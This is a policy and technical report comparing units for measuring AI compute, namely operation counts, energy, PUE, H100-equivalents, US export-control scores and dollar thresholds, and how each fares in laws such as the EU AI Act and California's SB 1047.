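# Measuring AI compute by energy and quality: alternatives to operation counts and money for reporting and regulation

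## What is being counted when we count compute?

Computing power, or "compute", is the processing resource a computer supplies to a task. Artificial intelligence uses a great deal of it. Developers train an AI model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Running the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, takes far less compute per request but happens constantly. Most of this work runs on specialised chips, chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), in data centres.

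Some governments now write rules that depend on how much compute a company owns or uses, so they need a unit to measure it. Most of these rules use arithmetic operations, money or, for buildings, electrical power in megawatts. Engineers, economists and policy researchers have also proposed measuring compute by energy, by energy weighted by its quality, by units that blend several properties of a chip, and by what the computing achieves. Some of these proposals were meant for markets or machine design, not regulation.

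### Why regulators want to count compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for governing AI through compute. It first argues that compute matters because models have grown more capable as developers used more of it in training. The compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, growing by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. The paper also argues that governments can control compute in ways they cannot control data, algorithms or talent, and gives four reasons.

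Compute is detectable when it is concentrated in large sites, because these need permits, cooling plant and a large grid connection. In early 2024, Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers with tens of thousands of chips, drawing up to dozens of megawatts. Meta's planned campus in Louisiana, an example in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, would draw five gigawatts, roughly a hundred times as much. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could still put such a site underground or inside another industrial facility. An inspector who found it would also still have to find out which models run there.

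Compute is also excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect other users, and two people cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm, and the US government failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is quantifiable, since inspectors can count chips and manufacturers publish their speed, memory and bandwidth. Its supply is also concentrated. Only ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. TSMC had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for advanced chips in 2020, and Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs. Those shares date from 2020 to 2023 and may have changed since.

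Quantifiability is the least certain of the four. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found no generally accepted standard for compute accounting, whereas money, energy and carbon emissions each have one. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also found no standard method for measuring the compute behind a model, but they did not think the details critical because training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 20 per cent error equals about seven weeks of growth, which hardly matters for a rule that picks out the largest models but would matter a good deal for a cap or a tax.

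### Four objects that rules try to count

"Compute" can mean how fast a single chip can calculate. US export controls use a score based on this speed to determine which chips companies may sell to Chinese buyers.

Compute can mean the capacity of a cluster, a group of chips that work as one system. The network then matters as well as the chips. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre that could perform more than $10^{20}$ operations per second and had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second.

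A training run uses a total amount of compute, whereas chips and clusters have a capacity even when they are switched off. Legal thresholds of $10^{25}$ operations in the EU and, while the executive order was in force, $10^{26}$ in the United States apply to this total. The total depends on which stages of training are counted. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, the total also includes compute used for generating synthetic data and for later fine-tuning.

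The remaining thing to count is a facility's continuing use, meaning everything a data centre does for all its customers over time. Energy efficiency rules apply to this use. eu-LISA, the EU's agency for large IT systems, charts efficiency figures for 2024 that European data centres submitted under an EU reporting scheme.

Simple arithmetic connects these objects. A cluster that just meets the American definition, running at full capacity, would reach $10^{26}$ operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days. But its owner may never train anything on it. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A cluster that spends all year on inference has a large capacity and a large continuing use but contributes nothing to any training run.

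### One chip running for one hour

The Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has become a common reference for measuring compute. One hour of running it is enough to introduce the basic quantities.

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Total compute is counted in FLOP, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Heim and Koessler give the example of an older chip, the A100, which performs $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week when running at 312 trillion FLOP/s.

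A chip's FLOP/s rate depends on numerical precision, the number of bits it uses for each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers coarser and the arithmetic faster. NVIDIA lists 67 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 at 32 bits, 1,979 trillion at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. The last two figures assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips multiplications by zero when at least two of every four values are zero. According to Construction Physics, training can hardly ever use this shortcut. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the chip, it gave rates with and without sparsity, and those without were half as high. Halving the 16-bit figure listed for the finished product gives about 990 trillion FLOP/s.

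No real job keeps a chip at its peak rate, because the chip has to wait for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak rate that a job achieves. Monitoring software also uses "utilisation" to mean the load that a chip reports, which can be near 100 per cent while the chip performs far fewer operations than it would at its peak rate.

A watt measures power, the rate of energy use, and equals one joule per second. A kilowatt-hour is the energy that a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. The H100 draws at most 700 watts, so it can use up to 0.7 kilowatt-hours in an hour. It shares a server with seven other H100s, along with processors, memory and fans, and the manufacturer rates the whole server at 10.2 kilowatts. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the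 measured power draw of such a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory. The server drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model with 13 billion parameters, at most 8.48 kilowatts in a stress test, and 1.86 kilowatts with no job running.

The building uses energy too. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty in AI Training Energy* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) defines power usage effectiveness (PUE) as a facility's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment draws at the plug. The excess over 1.0 goes to cooling, pumps and losses in power distribution. The industry average in 2026 was 1.52, according to Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026), while new large sites routinely report 1.3 or lower.

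| One H100 for one hour | Amount | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Operations at 32 bits | $0.24 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | peak rate |
| Operations at 16 bits | $3.6 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | peak rate, no sparsity |
| Operations at 8 bits | $7.1 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | peak rate, no sparsity |
| Operations at 16 bits, 40% utilisation | $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP | utilisation figure for illustration only |
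| Energy, chip alone | 0.70 kWh | maximum draw of 700 W |
| Energy, chip's share of the server | 0.99 kWh | one eighth of 7.92 kW |
| Energy, chip's share of the site | 1.5 kWh | PUE of 1.52 |

Changing the numerical precision alone can change the peak operation count by a factor of about thirty. The energy figure for a whole site is roughly twice the figure for its chips, mostly because the measurement boundary, which determines what equipment is counted, is wider. If a regulator asks for "the energy used" without specifying that boundary, the answers it gets won't be comparable.

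### What a unit of account does

Economists call the common unit in which people state prices a unit of account. *Money*, a primer by Asmundson and Oner from the International Monetary Fund, distinguishes this function of money from two others, saving and payment. OpenStax's *Defining Money by Its Functions* gives the example of an accountant who charges \$100 for a tax return, as much as two pairs of shoes at \$50 a pair. Because both prices are in dollars, people can compare the value of tax returns and shoes without bartering one for the other.

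A unit of account for compute would let an operator with different chips in several countries record them all in one column of a ledger and add them up. Nobody would need to buy or sell anything in the unit.

A unit of account for compute is different from a price, though the two are easily confused. Heim and Koessler assumed that an H100 rents for \$1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. If that rent doubled, the chip would do no more arithmetic than before. A unit of account also differs from a performance score, which ranks machines on a task and need not add up across them. For example, if two servers each take two seconds to answer a query, combining them does not make the response time four seconds or one second.

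Compute can also serve as a proxy for risk, which is hard to measure directly. According to Heim and Koessler, training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error on the training task), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. They therefore want compute thresholds to serve as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly argues that compute is a less direct indicator of risk than capabilities are, and should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Compute can still be a good unit of account, just as the kilogram is a good unit for measuring a cargo of chemicals even though weight is a poor guide to how poisonous the cargo is.

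### Six tests for a unit

Heim and Koessler list six features that make training compute useful to regulators. It tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to circumvent, can be known before training begins, can be verified from outside and tracks cost. They were judging it only as a trigger for scrutiny of single models, so their list does not cover whether amounts can be added together or whether different machines are comparable. Both matter when a rule covers whole fleets of machines. The tests below include the features from their list that still apply and add those a common unit needs.

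1. The unit adds up across sites. FLOP and joules do. PUE does not: sites at 1.3 and 1.5 do not make a site at 2.8, and even an average depends on whether large sites weigh more than small ones.
2. It compares unlike hardware. The same useful work on two makes of chip should produce about the same entry in the ledger.
3. It keeps its meaning over time. A threshold that catches a handful of companies this year should not catch hundreds in five years merely because the unit has changed in what it stands for.
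4. An outsider can measure it. An auditor, a cloud provider or a foreign government should be able to check the figure without seeing the model's design or its training data.
5. It resists manipulation. An operator should not be able to lower the figure without giving something up. PUE is weak here as well. Newkirk and colleagues note that fans inside a server count as computing equipment, so an operator who shifts cooling work from the building to those fans can improve the ratio without saving any energy.
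6. It tracks what the rule cares about. For a rule on electricity grids, energy is the very thing at stake. For a rule on dangerous capabilities, energy and operations are both proxies.

### Why one unit can pass for one object and fail for another

Power in megawatts is a useful measure for a facility, because the grid operator already meters the connection and an outsider can estimate the load from the size of the cooling plant. It is nearly useless for a training run, because it leaves out how long the run lasted and the facility's meter cannot separate one customer's job from the rest.

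Kilowatt-hours account for time, but they measure energy rather than the computing done with it. Latif and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice, on the same data and for the same number of passes, so the arithmetic was much the same. The run with 512 images in each batch used 123 kilowatt-hours, and the run with 4,096 used 30. Both figures are right for an electricity report, but as measures of the training run they differ by a factor of four for a reason that a regulator of AI models would not care about.

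Operation counts, by contrast, are easier to get for a single training run than for a whole data centre. A developer can calculate the FLOP of a planned run from the model's design and the amount of data. For a data centre, someone would have to collect the figure from every tenant for every job. Idle servers would add nothing to the total, though they still draw power and are capacity their owner could use later.

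FLOP/s is a convenient measure for a single chip because the chip's data sheet states it. A regulator can add up the rates of all the chips in a cluster, but the total can mislead. Construction Physics puts an H100 at roughly 50 to 100 times the computing capacity of an iPhone 16, so a hundred phones have a total FLOP/s equal to or higher than one H100's. But nobody could train a large model on a hundred phones wired together, because they lack the memory bandwidth and the fast connections that let thousands of H100s work on one job.

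## Where do operation counts fail?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States chose to measure training runs in arithmetic operations, and US officials have rated computers for export by operations per second for more than thirty years.

### The thresholds in law

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it poses, report serious incidents and secure it against theft. The Commission can also impose these duties on the developer of a model below the threshold. Paragraph 3 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary, but it was still $10^{25}$ in the 27 July 2026 version of the law, which the Commission published online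 as *Article 51*. Amendments that took effect that day postponed other parts of the Act but did not change the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

The European Commission uses a lower threshold of $10^{23}$ operations to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. When it designates models individually, Annex XIII of the Act (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets it measure training computation in FLOP or infer it from a combination of cost, time and energy consumption. The Act therefore already gives energy a small role, as one input for estimating an operation count.

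In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ "integer or floating-point operations", or $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The federal requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025, but two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use the same $10^{26}$ figure.

These laws do not agree on what an operation is. The EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so a developer who trained a model with whole-number arithmetic could argue that its count was zero. For that reason, Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier version of his paper with Koessler, advised the EU to write "operations" instead. The American order defined a floating-point operation too broadly, as any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers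 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, 2025). Read literally, that includes copying a number from one place to another, which engineers would not normally count.

### Two ways to estimate a training run

Developers estimate a training run's FLOP rather than measure it directly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to do so.

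One way starts from the model's size and its training data:

$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The computer uses about two to process the token, one multiplication and one addition, and about four to work backwards through the model and find out how to adjust each parameter. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives $6 \times 3.8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.3 \times 10^{12} \approx 7.5 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

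The other way starts from the hardware:

$$C = N \times L \times H \times U$$

This multiplies the number of chips $N$ by the running time in seconds $L$, the peak rate of each chip $H$ and the utilisation $U$. The Commission's example is a language model that took 370,000 hours of H100 time. At 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 per cent utilisation, that comes to about $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

The 50 per cent utilisation figure is an assumption. *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), written for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training between 20 and 60 per cent. Over that range, the same 370,000 hours could correspond to anything from $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ to $7.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP.

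When developers disclose all the inputs, operation counts can be estimated well. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues found that the short formula ($3.8 \times 10^{25}$) and a detailed calculation ($4.06 \times 10^{25}$) differed by about 6 per cent. Even when outsiders must guess some of the inputs, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 per cent. Estimation error is therefore a fairly minor problem compared with how to interpret the result.

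### Eight bits and sixteen bits

The European Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a training run of $10^{25}$ operations has the same legal count at 16 bits as at 8 bits. On 10,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, the 16-bit run takes about 29 days. At 8 bits the chips work twice as fast, so if utilisation stays the same, the run takes about 15 days and uses roughly half the energy.

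A rule about capabilities may be right to count operations without regard to their precision. According to Erben and colleagues, a model trained at 32 bits performs only marginally better than one trained at 16 bits with the same number of operations. A count that ignores the extra bits therefore loses little. It is less clear that this holds down to 4 bits.

Counting operations equally at every precision causes more trouble when the count is estimated from the chips, because a chip's peak rate $H$ depends on the precision. Davis (2025) reports in *AI’s growth calls for useful IT efficiency metrics* that, according to a panel of supercomputing specialists, AI training and inference now typically use 4-bit arithmetic. Erben and colleagues (2025) gave 16 bits as the industry standard, at least among developers who publish such details. These two formats imply peak rates that differ by a factor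 of four. A single run may also switch formats between phases, and the chip's utilisation log does not record which format was in use. Erben and colleagues suggest assuming the smallest format where jobs share a chip, and accept that this will overstate the count.

Davis recommends that data centres rate all their servers at 32 bits for consistency, and gives the rule of thumb that halving the bits doubles the operations per second. On an H100, that rule holds between 16 and 8 bits but not between 32 and 16. NVIDIA's 32-bit figure of 67 trillion FLOP/s is about a fifteenth of the dense 16-bit figure, because the 16-bit work runs on separate circuits that only multiply matrices. AI developers buy the H100 for these circuits, which a 32-bit rating leaves out.

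Networks such as BitNet are an extreme case. BitNet's designers reduced most parameters to one bit and replaced multiplications with additions, cutting energy use by a factor of 8.8 to 38.8 compared with ordinary arithmetic. Erben and colleagues say that developers of such models should count the operations they actually perform, but in a footnote they suggest shrinking the 6 in the short formula to 0.16. They divide 6 by about 38.3, the ratio of the energy used by ordinary arithmetic (7.66 picojoules) to that used by BitNet's (0.20 picojoules). BitNet's operations use less energy, but there aren't 38 times fewer of them, so the footnote's unit is weighted by energy even though it is still called FLOP. The energy figures also describe inference, which skips the backward pass. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on 60 trillion tokens comes to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP with the usual coefficient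 of 6, just over the EU threshold, and to $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ with 0.16.

### Zeros and idle parameters

An official who uses the H100's sparse peak rate from the data sheet instead of the dense one will double the estimated operation count for almost every training run. Erben and colleagues would count only multiplications that involve non-zero parameters.

A different kind of sparsity causes bigger errors. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network is divided into sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, when applied to the active parameters, and $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, six times the threshold, when applied to all of them.

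The first figure is the correct count, and the Commission offers its short formula only for certain "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. But developers adopted mixtures of experts because they get a better model for the same arithmetic. A dense model and a mixture of experts with equal counts are therefore not equally capable, and the count does not distinguish them.

### Waiting for data

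FLOP/s measures how fast a chip does arithmetic, but many jobs depend on how fast the chip can fetch numbers from memory. Text generation is the clearest case, because to produce one token for one user, a chip has to read every active parameter from memory and do two operations with each.

A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, requires 60 billion operations and 60 billion bytes of memory reads to generate one token. An H100 could do the arithmetic in about 0.06 milliseconds. Its memory delivers 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so the reading takes about 18 milliseconds, three hundred times as long. Operators compensate by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for every user. The number of users they can serve at once depends on the memory left after storing the parameters and on how long users will wait, and neither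 appears in a FLOP/s figure.

Training uses chips more fully, but Meta still reported utilisation of only 38 to 43 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B, and poorly tuned jobs may manage 10 to 20 per cent. Operators can also get more useful output from the same chips by arranging them differently. In 2025 Nvidia announced a platform that assigns the arithmetic-heavy phase of answering a request to one group of chips and the memory-heavy phase to another. Each group spends less time idle, but the total theoretical FLOP/s does not change.

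### Chips without a common operation

For most of the past decade, AI hardware meant GPUs and similar chips, such as Google's TPU. These chips have similar bottlenecks, so a higher peak operation rate usually meant a more useful chip. That is becoming less true as designs diverge.

Groq's LPU keeps its data in small, fast memory on the chip and has no external high-bandwidth memory, so a regulator who tracked external memory bandwidth would put it at zero. It actually moves data at 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times the H100's rate. Cerebras builds a single processor from an entire silicon wafer, which removes many of the links between chips that slow down a GPU cluster. FuriosaAI's RNGD chip works on larger blocks of arithmetic than a GPU does and does more calculation with each piece of data it fetches, so a given peak rate may yield more finished work. Taalas wires one model into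 the silicon, so its chip can't train anything even though it performs many operations per second.

These cases differ in what share of the rated operations a buyer can use, and for which jobs, although the multiplication itself hasn't changed. That share also varied among GPUs, but within a range narrow enough to ignore.

Forecasters could replace the single figure with a separate model for each family of chips, based on what limits it in architecture, manufacturing and deployment. GPUs lose the most performance to poor utilisation, while Cerebras is limited by how many wafers TSMC can connect in its special process. Separate models would probably predict the growth of computing better than one trend line. But they have no common unit, so they would not help a regulator who has to enter one total for a Groq system and an H100 cluster.

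### The same count achieves more each year

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so $10^{25}$ operations produce a more capable model today than when the EU chose that threshold. The EU's AI Act lists both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency" as reasons to change the threshold. Heim accepts the first reason but calls the second somewhat misplaced. Better hardware makes an operation cheaper but does not change what a given number of operations can achieve.

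Work done after the main training run weakens the link further. Heim estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Erben and colleagues examined Tülu 405B, which its developers built on Llama 3.1 405B. A tuning step that taught the model to prefer better answers took about $5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and was associated with a rise in the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was modest, but the step added very little to the operation count, and they warn that such methods can improve particular skills much more.

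Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its aim. It should fall as algorithms improve if the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of capability, but rise if the aim is to examine only the few most advanced models, because developers increase training compute four- to fivefold a year. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and recommend $10^{26}$ operations, since some projections had hundreds of models passing $10^{25}$ by 2026.

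Another proposal is to count "effective compute", which scales raw operations up for algorithmic progress. Heim argues against using it as a legal unit. The result would depend on which test was chosen to define "effective", and research on algorithmic progress is thin, with widely varying estimates. A developer would also know a model's effective compute only after training it, and publishing the figure would reveal to competitors how good the developer's algorithms were. Heim thinks companies could still use the measure internally.

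### Repairs in US export controls

Export officials have to compare machines, so they faced the precision problem long before anyone wrote a training threshold. In the 1990s they scored computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second. For each processor they multiplied the calculating rate $R$ by an adjustment for the word length $w$, the number of bits per number:

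$$TP = R \times \left(\frac{1}{3} + \frac{w}{96}\right)$$

They then added up the processors' scores, discounting every processor after the first by at least a quarter, and by more if slow links connected them. CTP therefore partly accounted for networking, but ordinary machines kept overtaking the licensing limit. As a result, the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia rose from 7,000 in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002.

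In 2006 the US replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP):

$$APP = \sum_i W_i \times R_i$$

$R_i$ is a processor's peak rate for operations of 64 bits or more. The weight $W_i$ is 0.9 for vector processors, the traditional kind in supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. This measure suited weapons simulation and weather models, but a chip with only 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, the kind AI needs, would score zero. The limit also rose, from 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second in 2006 to 70 trillion.

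For AI chips, the US introduced total processing performance (TPP) in 2022:

$$TPP = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies it by 2 because each step contains two operations. Officials use the dense rate, without sparsity, and take the highest score at any precision. An H100 scores $989 \times 16 \approx 15{,}800$ at 16 bits. At 8 bits the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the score is the same. At 32 bits the score is only $67 \times 32 \approx 2{,}100$, so it doesn't count.

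The weight of an 8-bit operation thus depends entirely on the rule.

| Precision | EU training count | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 16 bits | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 8 bits | 1 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.125 |

*Weight of one operation relative to a 64-bit operation, leaving aside discounts for the type or number of processors.*

TPP solved the precision problem reasonably well, but it left out the speed of links between chips, and chip designers promptly exploited that. The 2022 rule covered chips that both scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for Chinese customers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

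In 2023 the US dropped the link test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The main control now applies to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19. The density test is meant to catch small, fast chips that a buyer could combine in large numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,700 would need nearly 800 square millimetres of silicon to stay under 5.92, which is expensive.

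Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just under a 2,400 limit in a lighter tier of the rule. But it had faster memory than the H100, and text generation depends mostly on memory. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link bandwidth. Officials had spent three decades adjusting the weights in a single score, but more recent rules pair a TPP limit of 21,000 with a memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 gigabytes per second and treat chips below both limits more leniently.

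### H100-equivalents

People often describe a fleet of chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate by the H100's and adding up the results. An A100 has a peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, so a thousand A100s count as about 315 H100s. The unit is easy to picture, can be added across sites, and converts directly from TPP. A US rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped before companies had to comply, would have capped many countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s.

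The conversion has every weakness of the peak rate. Precision alone can change the result. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it counts as only 0.16 of an H100 training at 8 bits, half the earlier figure. The conversion also leaves out memory.

| Chip | Peak rate at 16 bits, dense (trillion FLOP/s) | H100-equivalents | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
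| A100 | 312 | 0.32 | 4,992 | 2.0 |
| H20 | 148 | 0.15 | 2,368 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 989 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 989 | 1.00 | 15,800 | 4.8 |

Measured in H100-equivalents, the H200 and the H100 count the same, although the H200 can read its memory 43 per cent faster. An H20 counts for less than half an A100 but can read its memory twice as fast. This ranking is about right for training, where arithmetic dominates, but it could be badly wrong for a data centre that mostly answers users' requests. H100-equivalents also leave out the network, the power draw and how much of the time the chip is switched on.

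### The defence of FLOP

Supporters of compute thresholds concede most of these points but still want the thresholds. Their best argument is that a developer can calculate the FLOP before training, when there is no model to test for capabilities but there is still time to secure the site against theft. The developer can do this because it has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts. Erben and colleagues think developers would typically know one to three weeks before the main run begins that a model will exceed the threshold.

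Heim also argues that the count is hard to game. Computing is expensive, so developers already avoid using more than they need, and a company that used even less to escape a rule would usually end up with a weaker model. Splitting the work among cloud providers wouldn't help much. A new generation of models takes about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold is just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to keep each share below it. Heim's argument is persuasive for the main training run but weaker for distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one, because the European Commission lets developers leave the larger model's training out of the count.

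The remaining argument is that a first filter can be crude. Heim compares the threshold to the weight limits that sort vehicles into classes, and Pistillo and colleagues treat it as a trigger for closer scrutiny. A twofold error equals only a few months of growth in training compute. A 20-fold gain from later enhancements equals about two years of growth, which is harder to dismiss, and Heim suggests setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for it.

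Operation counts also drift as prices fall. Better chips make a fixed number of operations cheaper, so smaller developers can reach a threshold that lawmakers meant for the largest. California's legislature responded to this problem in 2024 by adding a second test to SB 1047, which the governor then vetoed. The first draft covered models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The final version, as Pistillo and colleagues note, also required that the computing cost more than \$100 million. At \$1.80 for an hour of H100 time and 40 per cent utilisation, $10^{26}$ operations cost about \$126 million, so the two tests initially covered nearly the same models. If the rental price had fallen by little more than a fifth, a model could have passed the operations threshold while costing less than \$100 million to train.

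## Where does money fail as a measure of compute?

A dollar figure can measure the cost of a training run, a company's capital spending on chips and buildings, or its revenue from customers. California's vetoed bill used training cost, while later state laws use revenue. Analysts often use capital spending to compare companies or countries, but neither the bill nor those laws do. The three amounts can differ widely. For example, a start-up that rents its chips could spend \$150 million on a training run in a year when it had no capital spending or revenue.

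### The cost of a training run

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered only models that exceeded both its operations threshold and its \$100 million cost threshold. Developers would have calculated the cost themselves from the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A separate test would have covered anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations at a cost of more than \$10 million.

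Supporters of SB 1047 explained in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that the bill would apply only to the very few developers who make the most expensive models. A company that can spend \$100 million on one training run can presumably also afford the safety plan and yearly outside audit the bill required.

New York's legislature passed a similar test in 2025 in the original RAISE Act. The act applied to developers who had spent more than \$100 million in total on compute for training frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The text on the New York State Senate's website counted only the compute for a model's final training run, valued at average published US cloud prices.

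The Illinois General Assembly's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a frontier model as one that took more than $10^{26}$ operations or had a compute cost above \$100 million, whereas California's definition requires both. The Illinois bill has no rule for calculating that cost.

### The same run at two prices

Suppose a developer plans a run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations on H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. Each chip completes about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ operations an hour, so the run takes about 84 million chip-hours. The table shows the run's cost at the \$1.80 per chip-hour that Heim and Koessler assumed and at a hypothetical \$1.10.

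| Rent for one H100-hour | Cost of the run | California's SB 1047 ("and") | Illinois bill ("or") |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$1.80 | \$152 million | applies | applies |
| \$1.10 | \$93 million | does not apply | applies |

Both rows describe the same model. If the law joins its operations and cost thresholds with "and", models can drop out of its scope when rents fall. If it joins them with "or", smaller models can come into scope when rents rise. At \$3 per chip-hour, \$100 million buys only about $4.7 \times 10^{25}$ operations, less than half the operations threshold.

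California could not easily have corrected for a fall in the price of compute. Inside Global Tech pointed out that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold. The \$93 million run would therefore have been exempt whatever operations threshold the agency chose.

Any law that sets limits in both dollars and operations implies an exchange rate between them. SB 1047's main test implied $10^{18}$ operations per dollar, and its fine-tuning test implied three times as many. At a rent of \$1.80 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, a dollar buys about $0.8 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Rents would therefore have had to fall by about a fifth before a model could reach the main test's operations limit while staying below its cost limit, and by almost three quarters for the fine-tuning test.

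### Why the price keeps moving

Rents rise when chips are scarce and fall when newer chips do the same work for less. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does \$1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the price of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, at about \$2.6 million. A server with eight older H200 GPUs costs about \$450,000, or about \$4 million for 72 GPUs. By ChinaTalk's estimates of speed, the newer hardware costs roughly \$22,000 per petaFLOP/s ($10^{15}$ operations per second) and the older roughly \$61,000.

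That is a nearly threefold gap between products on sale at the same time. The figure is rough, since ChinaTalk warns that hardware prices vary a lot and that companies do not disclose them, but it gives an idea of the pressure on anyone renting out H200s. In a shortage, they can still charge enough to recover what they paid, but they probably can't once the newer racks are plentiful.

A fixed dollar threshold therefore corresponds to more operations each year. If a dollar bought 30 per cent more operations each year, for example, it would buy 3.7 times as many after five years. SB 1047 would have added to this increase by raising its dollar figures each year in line with California's consumer price index, which reflects the price of goods such as groceries and housing, not the price of computing. At 3 per cent inflation, \$100 million would become \$116 million after five years, which would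 buy 4.3 times as many operations as the original \$100 million.

A dollar threshold is the better choice if the legislature wants to spare firms of modest means, because it does not reach smaller firms as computing gets cheaper. But it is a poor way to catch every model above a fixed amount of training compute, since falling prices let more of those models come in under the threshold.

### Prices inside a company

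A company that owns its chips pays no rent, so it has to decide what an hour of chip time costs. At ChinaTalk's server price, each H200 costs about \$56,000. ChinaTalk assumes that data-centre GPUs last about three years. Spread over three years of continuous use, the price comes to \$2.14 an hour, and over six years to \$1.07. An H200 has the same peak rate as an H100, so the run in the example would cost \$180 million with a three-year lifespan and \$90 million with a six-year one, before electricity and the building. The company could therefore move the run across a \$100 million threshold by changing the lifespan it assumes.

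Prices between affiliates are also an unreliable measure of compute. A cloud company that rents chips to its own AI laboratory can set almost any rent, because the money stays in the group.

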